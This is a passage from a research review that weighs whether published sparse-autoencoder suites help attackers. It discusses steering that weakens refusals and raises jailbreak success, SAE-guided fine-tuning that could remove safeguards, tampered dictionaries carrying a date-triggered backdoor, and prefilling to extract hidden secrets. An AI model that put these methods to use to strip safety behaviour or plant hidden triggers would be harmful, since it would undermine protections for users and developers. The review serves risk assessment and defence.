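Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did use random directions, and set the strength so that features and random directions distorted the model's activations by about the same amount. They found that features caused much more damage. But they measured damage to performance on ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe or explaining how an engine works.

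On Qwen3 1.7B, suppressing three related features together made the model fill 7 of 72 answers with meaningless placeholders. A recipe, for example, kept its layout but had codes where the ingredients should be. With random directions, this happened in 6 of 2,400 answers. On Gemma 2 2B, steering three features together made 58.3% of answers to ordinary tasks break down, compared with 1.7% for random directions.

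These results are compatible with the tie in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Korznikov's team sampled features one at a time, whereas the large effects here came from suppressing groups of related features. Suppressing a single feature on Qwen produced placeholders in only 1 of 90 answers. A response full of placeholders would also count as safe under Korznikov's rules, because an unusable recipe is not a harmful answer.

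| Study | Comparison | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Sampled SAE features and random directions | Harmful answers, with gibberish counted as safe | 4.6% for both (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| He and colleagues | A chosen feature and a random feature | Refusal phrases, with gibberish counted as not refusing | 95% and 2.3% (Qwen3 4B) |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Three related features and random directions | Placeholder text, mostly in ordinary tasks | 9.7% and 0.25% (Qwen3 1.7B) |

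Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that in any such experiment, the common practice of checking for repeated words or very short answers can miss broken output. In some conditions this check found no problems even though word variety in the answers had fallen to about a third of normal. Steering in random directions also reduced word variety, by about a third, so a random control is not equivalent to an unsteered model. A good test needs both, and a judge that can tell a coherent answer from a damaged one.

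### Ordinary steering vectors

Random directions are a weak baseline, because someone who wants to change a particular behaviour would more likely use an ordinary steering vector, which is found by comparing activations without an SAE.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They deliberately avoided traits tied directly to refusal. They used JailbreakBench, and their judge, GPT-4o-mini, put incomprehensible answers in a separate category.

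When the models received the harmful requests as written, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers added simple jailbreak text, the change ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering, 42% with a self-awareness vector, and 80% with the vector and a jailbreak.

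That 42% is one of the most extreme results from a small set of vectors, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of Korznikov's 1,000 SAE features, which worked on 35 of the 100 requests, than with the 4.6% average. The models and judges differ, but on these numbers the SAE has no obvious advantage, even over vectors that weren't meant to affect refusal.

Li's team tested whether the refusal direction could explain the vectors' effects on safety. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed against that direction, the more it raised the success of one type of jailbreak, and this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors. But when the researchers removed the overlapping part from each vector, the effects on safety typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. The refusal direction is therefore a good predictor of which vectors are dangerous, but only part of the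 cause.

Korznikov's most effective features hardly overlapped with the refusal direction, so steering seems to weaken refusals in at least two ways, by pushing against the refusal direction or by disturbing the model more generally. An attacker would presumably prefer to target refusal itself, which doesn't require a suite. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* by Arditi and colleagues, who used ordinary steering to both strengthen and weaken refusals in a range of models. Published work has also used SAE features and transcoders to turn refusals off.

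There is a mathematical reason to expect the two approaches to have similar reach. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, show that steering with any fixed combination of SAE features amounts to adding one ordinary vector. Let δ be the list of amounts by which someone changes the features. The steered activation is the decoded result plus the original reconstruction error:

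h' = [W_dec(f(h) + δ) + b_dec] + [h − W_dec f(h) − b_dec]

h' = h + W_dec δ

The terms with f(h) and b_dec cancel, leaving the original activation plus W_dec δ, a fixed vector. Assogba and colleagues ran both calculations on four models, and the results differed by less than one part in a million on average. The equivalence does not apply to methods that hold a feature at a set value, because the amount they add or subtract depends on the text.

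For fixed steering, an SAE's only possible advantage is helping someone find a better vector, because an ordinary vector can produce any change that an SAE can. The best evidence that SAEs sometimes help in this way comes from attempts to make models refuse more.

### Steering towards refusal

O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already been through extensive safety training. They compared the result with a much easier method, a standing instruction telling the model to consider safety before it answers. Their tests included WildGuard, which contains disguised harmful requests, and Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns.

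| Measure | No steering | Safety instruction | Gentler SAE steering | Stronger SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success rate of Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

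SAE steering was much better than the instruction at getting the model to refuse disguised requests. But at the stronger setting, the model also refused two thirds of harmless requests, and its mathematics score fell by more than half. Its MMLU score of 36% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Against Crescendo, the instruction worked slightly better than even the stronger steering and barely reduced general ability.

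The researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a question on the ability tests. It tried to answer but got more wrong. They also found that strengthening an unrelated philosophy feature could reduce scores even more. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering in general rather than from a special link between refusing and reasoning.

A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 60% to 80%, while the MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%. He et al. found a similar side effect in Qwen3 4B, where the feature that raised refusals of harmful XSTest requests to 95% also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 52%.

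Assogba's team, at Apple and ETH Zurich, got better results with CC-Delta, a method that steers with many features at once, often tens or hundreds. It uses SAEs that were already public, including some from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The team tested it against thirteen kinds of jailbreak. They scored safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less harmful answers, and measured general ability by knowledge, instruction-following and fluency.

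The next table gives the safety scores on the main set of twelve jailbreaks. For the two steering methods, it shows the best score the researchers could get without lowering any measure of ability by more than 10 points. The reminder is a short text, added to the user's request, that tells the model to behave responsibly.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary steering | CC-Delta | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
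| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta beat ordinary steering on all four models, by 0.4 to 13.1 points. The advantage was often larger against the thirteenth jailbreak, PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewording a request in response to the target's answers. When a 25-point loss of ability was allowed, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67, while ordinary steering raised it only to 18. On Gemma 2 9B, the score was 34 with CC-Delta and 22 with ordinary steering.

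The SAE's dictionary seems to have mattered, because stronger steering no longer improved safety when the researchers applied a central part of their method to ordinary activations. This is the clearest sign from these experiments that an SAE can help someone find a better steering vector.

The other comparisons are less favorable to CC-Delta. On Llama, the reminder did better and left general ability intact. On Qwen2.5, a form of fine-tuning scored 79.5 and reduced ability less than CC-Delta did, though on Llama the same training cut the model's combined ability score by more than half.

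The researchers also tried OpenAI's moderation tool as a filter on incoming requests. It scored between 79 and 84 for safety on the main set, higher than CC-Delta reached on any of the four models within the 10-point limit. CC-Delta could score higher if its user accepted a larger loss of ability. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the ability scores do not count harmless requests that it might block.

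Disguised requests like those released with *REINS* are a useful test of such defences, because a model that reacts only to alarming words could do well on blunt requests and still miss a harmful purpose.

### What an attacker would gain

Assogba and colleagues acknowledge that people could use feature discovery and steering to cause harm. If a dictionary can help find a vector that blocks jailbreaks with less damage to the model, it might also help find one that weakens refusals with less damage. This seems the most plausible way for a published suite to add risk here.

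The defensive results suggest that skilled users would benefit more from published SAEs than beginners would. CC-Delta does not rely on feature labels, and many of the features it used on Llama had labels that seemed unrelated to jailbreaks, including a highly ranked one about musicians. A beginner who searched Neuronpedia for "refusal" would not find a set of features like this. Someone able to analyse a whole dictionary might, but that person could probably also fine-tune the model or train an SAE.

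O'Brien's team argue that misuse of their method requires access to the weights and "does not expand the threat surface beyond existing techniques", such as fine-tuning. They did not test a fine-tuned model, but their argument is convincing when it comes to getting a model to comply. However, none of these experiments compares the quality of harmful answers from an SAE-steered model with the quality of those from a fine-tuned copy.

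The averages in *The Rogue Scalpel* are also little evidence about a skilled attacker, who would choose features for the purpose instead of sampling them blindly, combine them, add jailbreak text and try again after each failure. In Li's results, adding a simple jailbreak raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 42% to 80%. But the attacker could do all of this with ordinary vectors too. Even retrying does not favour the SAE, because at a 4.6% success rate per attempt, success would take about 22 attempts on average with either kind of direction if every request were equally hard.

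Most of the models in these experiments were small. The largest one steered with an SAE was Gemma 2 9B, although developers have published SAEs for much larger models. Korznikov's tests on a 70-billion-parameter model used only random directions. Li's team found that steering changed the success of jailbreaks more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, so results from small models could understate how easily larger ones lose their refusals. However, Li's team found this effect with ordinary steering vectors, and it is unknown whether SAEs become more or less effective relative to these vectors as models grow.

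In a compliance rate, a weak model's useless answer also counts the same as a capable model's correct one. Korznikov's judge checked for details that would make a harmful act easier, which is stricter than checking that the answer contains no apology. But an 8-billion-parameter model cannot reliably assess whether a technical procedure would work. The people who checked its verdicts followed the same written rules and did not test the procedures.

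Lost accuracy matters less for some harms than for others. A scam email only has to persuade, and a reader can judge it on sight. Malware has to run and a chemical procedure has to work, so small mistakes can make either useless. If steering away from refusal reduces a model's accuracy as much as O'Brien's stronger steering did, many answers to technical requests that count as successful attacks would fail in practice.

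## Experiments on editing models and on tampered dictionaries

Unlike steering, which lasts only while the program runs, an edit to the weights is permanent. Training can make subtler edits than blocking a single direction, because it adjusts many weights at once and can balance several goals. Researchers have used published SAEs to guide such training, mostly to correct faults or remove dangerous knowledge. Their experiments give some idea of how much a suite would help someone remove a safeguard instead.

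### How a feature can guide training

Fine-tuning makes a set of example answers more probable by reducing an error called the cross-entropy loss. A developer can add a second term that depends on an SAE feature:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × feature loss

The weight of the second term is set by λ. For each piece of training text, the SAE computes the feature's score from the model's activation, and a high score increases the loss. Because the SAE's parameters stay fixed, training can reduce this term only by changing the model so its activations contain less of the feature. The finished model runs without the SAE.

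*Qwen-Scope* includes experiments on unexpected code-switching, in which a model slips into a language the user didn't ask for. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on good answers but doesn't directly penalize a stray Chinese phrase. The Qwen team first looked for features that fire mainly on one language. The Chinese feature's score rose over the tokens leading up to a switch, and subtracting its direction just before the switch made switching less common. Subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect.

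The team then built the feature loss from these scores:

feature loss = average, over text in other languages, of Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α_j)

Here f_s(x) is the score of feature s before the SAE sets low scores to zero, α_j is the usual score in language j, and the sum runs over the features for the unwanted language. If a Chinese feature usually scores −1.5 on English text, an activation that scores 0.5 adds 2 to the loss, and one that scores −2 adds nothing. If the baseline were zero, a rise from −1.5 to −0.1 would add nothing to the loss.

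The next table shows the percentage of answers that contained an unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours the highest-scoring ones.

| Model and unwanted language | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and GRPO | Fine-tuning with another penalty | Fine-tuning with the SAE loss |
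|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE loss cut switches to Chinese by nearly three quarters on the smaller model but by less than a third on the larger one, where it beat the other two methods by 0.04 percentage points, or four answers in 10,000. In a second run with 110,000 examples, GRPO did slightly better than the SAE loss at keeping Russian out of the larger model's answers. Effects on general ability were small, with some scores rising and others falling. The largest fall was 2.9 points, on a test of common sense.

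The feature helped, though its advantage over simpler training was sometimes tiny. These were base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests, and the fault was already rare. Reducing a rare fault is a different task from removing refusals from a model that refuses almost every harmful request.

### Steered answers and feature-guided data

In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the team first tried steering the model to write better answers than it would otherwise produce, so that training could reward those answers. This failed because steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps. Steering could also make the text less fluent, and the model might then have learned to imitate the less fluent text.

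They had more success with bad answers, since "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". This time they targeted endless repetition. A feature loss would have been risky because the same features were active when the model had good reason to repeat something, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. Instead, for each prompt, the team added one answer steered towards repetition to a group of ordinary answers. The scoring system could then give that answer a low score, and the model learned to avoid a fault that would otherwise rarely have appeared in training.

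In all three models, which had 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, training with the steered answer reduced repetition much faster and further than the same training without it. Effects on other abilities varied, with the largest model gaining 5.8 points on school mathematics in several languages and the 8-billion-parameter model losing 2.1 points on following instructions.

An attacker could in principle use the same method to train a model not to refuse, but would probably gain little from it. The method helps by supplying examples that ordinary training rarely produces, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests produces plenty of refusals without steering. The failed first attempt is also mild evidence that steering could not make a model's harmful answers more competent.

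Another experiment used features to decide what training data to write. The team listed safety-relevant features of Qwen3 8B, had another model write requests matching the features' descriptions, and kept only the requests that activated the intended feature. In the next comparison, half of the 8,000 safety examples were real, and the other half came from this process or a less targeted one.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall safety accuracy |
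|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-guided synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Feature-guided data gave nearly the same overall accuracy as fifteen times as many real examples. But the improvement came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests got through than with either of the other sets of 8,000. Features might also reduce the number of examples an attacker needs to weaken a model, but the team did not test that.

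### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping the rest. It resembles removing a safeguard because in both cases someone picks out one thing the model has learned and trains or steers it away.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used two small Gemma models and the biology part of WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

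Setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The researchers had to set it to a negative value whenever it fired, which pushes the activation away from the concept. One question concerned antibiotic resistance in bats, and the feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting this feature to around −20 made the model more than 99% confident in a wrong answer. The edit worked in 19 of the 24 orders, with no loss on unrelated questions. Because the feature responds to ordinary biology, however, suppressing it could plausibly also affect harmless questions about evolution.

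Using 10 to 50 features at once, the method could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. But it did more damage to answers in subjects such as history and geography. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve to compete with RMU. Their method also didn't change the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could recover the knowledge by running it without the SAE.

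Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, made the change permanent. They used Llama Scope and Gemma Scope to find features that were more active on hazardous text than on related harmless text, then fine-tuned the models with a loss in three parts:

total loss = α × unlearning + β × retention + γ × coherence

The unlearning part penalises the chosen features on hazardous text. The retention part penalises drift from the original activations on harmless text, and the coherence part does the same on a few sample sentences to keep the model's writing fluent. Training used LoRA, which learns small add-on matrices instead of changing every weight.

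The experiments compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which also fine-tunes the model without SAEs, and tried 200 settings for each method. The table shows the results for biology. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions, and fluency is scored from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
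| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

On Llama, CRISP removed more of the hazardous knowledge than the other methods and did less damage. On Gemma, it removed slightly less than the others but kept nearly all of the model's ordinary biology knowledge, though the edited model wrote noticeably less fluently on biological topics. CRISP's advantage was smaller on hacking questions, where there was less knowledge to remove. The unedited Gemma model scored only 33.9% on them.

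This is better evidence for SAEs than anything in the refusal experiments, because the rival methods were serious and the researchers tuned all of them. As with CC-Delta, the feature labels mattered little. One feature that CRISP suppressed in Gemma had a label about flowers but also fired on text about viral replication.

Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may survive in a form their method misses, and they did not test whether an attacker could extract it. A model can score low on multiple-choice questions even if it still contains the answers. They also mention concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), proposed by Casademunt and co-authors in 2025, which uses SAE concepts to keep a model from learning unintended lessons during fine-tuning, not to remove knowledge it already has.

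Dictionary size may affect how precise such an edit can be. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author. They divided the increase in the model's error on that author by the increase on the others, so a higher ratio means a more precise edit. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, the ratio rose from 3.1 to 6.1 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 on GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly on GPT-2 Small.

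If the trend continues in larger models, the very wide dictionaries in recent suites could allow cleaner edits than the early experiments did. But all the experiments together used only 100 hours on a single graphics processor, so training one's own wide dictionary for a small model takes little compute.

### Removing a safeguard

A feature loss works the same way whether the feature represents a fault or a safeguard. If someone targeted features involved in refusing instead of the Chinese features, and used harmful requests as the training text, the same procedure would train the model to refuse less. Hatua and colleagues warn that techniques like theirs could "weaken safety behavior" or suppress inconvenient facts.

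Training might even suit this purpose better than steering, because Goodfire often needed several features to prevent a behaviour, and a feature loss can cover many features in several layers at once. Training could still fail if the model learned to keep those features inactive while refusing through a mechanism that the SAE does not capture.

There appears to be no published study that removes a safeguard with an SAE-guided loss and compares the result with plain fine-tuning. There is extensive evidence that plain fine-tuning weakens safeguards. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) describes how both open and closed models lose safety training, whether developers fine-tune all the weights or use LoRA. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) cites several studies with the same finding. Much of this damage occurs when developers are only trying to make a model more useful.

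Even without a direct comparison, an SAE suite can't be expected to make the job easier for a beginner. Training with a feature loss requires everything that plain fine-tuning does, such as preparing examples and finding the hardware, plus loading an SAE, choosing features and setting λ. At most, the SAE could give a skilled person a better result, perhaps a model that complies while keeping more of its abilities. CRISP's results make this possibility worth taking seriously, since its main strength was preserving related knowledge. A useful test would give both methods the same examples and computing time, then compare the accuracy of the harmful answers as well as the number of refusals.

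### How SAEs compare with simpler tools

The widest comparison of steering methods is less favourable to SAEs. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one of them made the result zero.

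They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, measured as the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
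| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means, which produces an ordinary steering vector, beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but not steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the feature labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

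*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) showed that better labels improve steering. They matched Gemma Scope features to the tags people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. For several subjects, the SAEs came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though prompting remained ahead. The features introduced their concepts nearly as well as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap must come from reduced fluency or worse instruction-following.

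The comparison with LoRA is biased toward the SAEs. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the SAEs on new and often simpler ones, for which prompting scores also rose. They also chose features that looked likely to steer well and matched any tag. Someone who wants to change a particular behaviour, such as refusal, may not find a good feature for it.

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made the largest suite, wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the release would still be useful to others. That decision was about how to spend researchers' time, so it is only weak evidence about what others could do with the published files.

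SAEs are weak tools for developers, and mostly also for attackers who want to remove refusals from an open model. These attackers can also use the methods that beat SAEs in *AxBench*, except simple prompting, which refusals are meant to withstand. Jørgensen and Hansen reach the same conclusion about their own work, calling the added risk "insignificant compared to standard finetuning approaches".

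The inference is less reliable where attackers and developers need different things. A developer needs a safeguard to work on nearly every request without degrading ordinary answers, so it has little use for a method that succeeds one time in five. An attacker can use such a method by retrying and discarding the failures. *AxBench* averages over all answers, so its scores reflect a method's usefulness to developers better than its usefulness to attackers.

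A skilled attacker may also be able to avoid the features with the worst side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured the side effects of steering with 300 features in each of four models, then tried to predict them from statistics that take little compute, such as how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to have milder side effects disturbed fewer other features, but their effects were no more consistent from one text to the next. On Gemma 2 2B, the benefit was only partial.

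The inference fails altogether when the attacker wants to make a model worse for someone else. The attacker then has little reason to avoid side effects, and the Qwen team's experience suggests that bad behaviour is easier to produce than good behaviour.

### Tampered dictionaries

The tampered SAEs built by Ahlers and colleagues are an attack of this kind, aimed at developers who download an SAE and replace the model's original activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The developer controls the model, the prompts and the code. The attacker alters the SAE before publishing it and has no access afterwards, so the attack depends entirely on the altered file.

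These SAEs added a harmless line of code that prints "Hello World". The researchers told the model to include the line in its answers, then trained the decoder on those answers with the instruction removed. They trained each decoder on 25 tasks and tested it on 139 others. The models never produced the line on their own or with the original SAEs.

| Model | Least successful layer | Median layer | Most successful layer | Line actually ran (median layer) |
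|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.9% | 87.8% | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 70.1% |

A version that activates only on a particular cue would be more dangerous. The researchers tried to make the line appear when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. At one early layer of Gemma, this worked on 98.6% of tasks with no false positives. It was unreliable at most layers, with a median success rate between 9% and 14%, depending on the model. But an attacker can choose the layer, so the best result matters more than the median.

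The usual quality checks would often miss the tampering. It leaves the encoder unchanged, and the error in reconstructing activations rose by less than 5% in every SAE tested. Tests of how well a user can edit features also gave similar scores before and after. One Qwen SAE did get clearly worse on a standard quality measure, falling from 77% to 60%. But on Llama, models with the tampered SAEs solved more programming tasks than those with the originals, 33.8% against 20.1% at the median, so a developer comparing the two files on that test would have preferred the tampered one.

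How someone uses the SAE matters a great deal. A person who only looks at which features fire never runs the decoder. Some steering code also adds the reconstruction error back after decoding, as Goodfire's does. If D is the tampered decoder and the user has changed no features, the result is

h' = D(f(h)) + [h − D(f(h))] = h

If the user changes no features, the tampered output cancels and the model behaves normally. When the user changes a feature, only the altered direction of that feature affects the model. Ahlers and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but based on the algebra, their attack seems to threaten mainly people who replace the activation outright.

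The researchers propose other defences that they did not test. Publishers could sign their files or post a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Either would let users detect an altered copy of a well-known suite, but would not protect them from a malicious publisher. Users could also compare a model's answers with and without the SAE, while varying details such as the date in case one of them is a cue.

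The experiments do not show how well the attack would work with a real payload. The researchers used a single conspicuous line and trained each SAE once. A subtle security flaw might be harder to teach, though it would be harder for the user to notice. Withholding official suites would do little to prevent the attack, since developers who still wanted an SAE would have to rely more on files from strangers.

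## Experiments on copying abilities and drawing out hidden knowledge

Removing refusals and editing weights both change what a model will do, but someone might also use a suite to take something from a model. They might try to make the model reveal a fact or use an ability it already has, give the same ability to another model, or rebuild the model from the published files. These goals require very different information, so success at one is little evidence of success at another.

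### Secrets planted in models

To test ways of drawing out hidden knowledge, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made three kinds of such models by fine-tuning open models that already had public SAEs.

| Model | What it hid | What it did with the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | A single word: gold, moon or flag | Gave hints about the word but would not say it |
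| Gemma 2 9B | Whether the user was male or female | Gave advice suited to that gender but denied knowing it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | An instruction written in Base64, a simple text code | Followed the instruction but would not decode it |

A smaller language model acted as an auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for, read one request and one answer, and then guessed. In some trials it also saw which SAE features were active in the larger model. Hundreds of features can be active at once, so the researchers ranked them:

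score = average activation × log(1 / how often the feature fires)

The second factor lowers the rank of features that fire on almost any text. A feature with an average activation of 10 that fires on half of all tokens scores about 7, while one with an average activation of 4 that fires on one token in a thousand scores about 28. For the model hiding "gold", the top 50 labels included several about gold and precious metals and one about yellow fever.

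On ordinary requests, this information made the auditor's guesses more accurate in most settings. The SAEs were detecting the secret itself, because features taken from the models before they learned their secrets either gave the auditor no help or misled it. The exception was the Llama model, which could already decode a little Base64.

SAEs did less well when the auditor asked for the secret outright. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret internally, which leaves the SAE little to find. The most effective methods used only text. In one, called prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the hidden instruction and the user's gender. SAEs also helped in both cases, but less.

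No method worked well on the hidden word in the main test. In a follow-up, prefilling worked much better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, probably because training had suppressed only the English word.

Prefilling takes some trial and error. In preliminary tests on the gender model, ten different openings gave success rates from 45% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. But anyone running an open model can try as many openings as they like without a sparse autoencoder suite.

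Even among methods that use the model's internals, SAEs had no clear advantage. The logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier activation to see which words that activation makes most likely, also helped the auditor, and it requires the model's weights but no SAE. Lists of words generally helped more than SAE feature labels, which were often too broad for guessing a specific secret.

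These comparisons may understate what a full suite could do. The only public SAE for the Llama model covered one layer, so the researchers couldn't test whether another layer worked better. On the other hand, the secrets were simple and came from a single round of fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, this training left such strong traces that the internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the hidden word, until the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

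Dangerous knowledge would probably be harder to extract this way. A few active features can point to "gold", but a laboratory procedure consists of many connected details in the right order. Features might show that a model is representing a pathogen without showing how to grow it. Someone who wanted the procedure would still have to make the model write it out.

### Steering towards better reasoning

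Drawing out an ability is also harder than drawing out a single fact, because the model has to carry out each step correctly. For example, the Qwen team tried to steer models towards better answers and failed, but *Qwen-Scope* gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how badly.

Part of the difficulty may be that features which seem to represent reasoning often represent the way reasoning is written. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. They used several open models and SAEs, including some from Gemma Scope 2, and took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

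They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that activated the feature despite containing no reasoning, and reworded reasoning that kept the logic but did not activate the feature. None of the 248 passed both tests. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

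Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

The vector v is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. In the simplified SAE, a penalty λ on feature strength reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero.

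With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. If g is spread over four directions, each coefficient is typically about 0.5, and about half of g's squared length remains on average. If g is spread over 100 directions, each coefficient is typically about 0.1, so most fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and only about 1% of the squared length remains. In that case, the SAE keeps the cue but loses most of the reasoning. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the researchers prove a similar result for the TopK rule that Qwen's suite uses.

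They also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked features from one layer. Without steering, the model solved 26.7% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and correctly answered 37.9% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

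Two of the features pushed the GPQA score below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that steering damaged the answers themselves, perhaps by making some of them unreadable.

Three features tested at one steering strength are a small sample. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, so steering with a well-chosen group might work better. Other researchers had found that steering with supposed reasoning features made models write longer reasoning and sound more confident, but neither effect makes an answer correct.

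### Resa

The strongest apparent evidence that SAEs can transfer an ability comes from *Resa*, in which Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mathematics and science problems. Training each model cost about $1 and took around 20 minutes on two graphics processors. The models scored about as well as ones trained by reinforcement learning, which cost over 2,000 times as much in the most expensive comparison.

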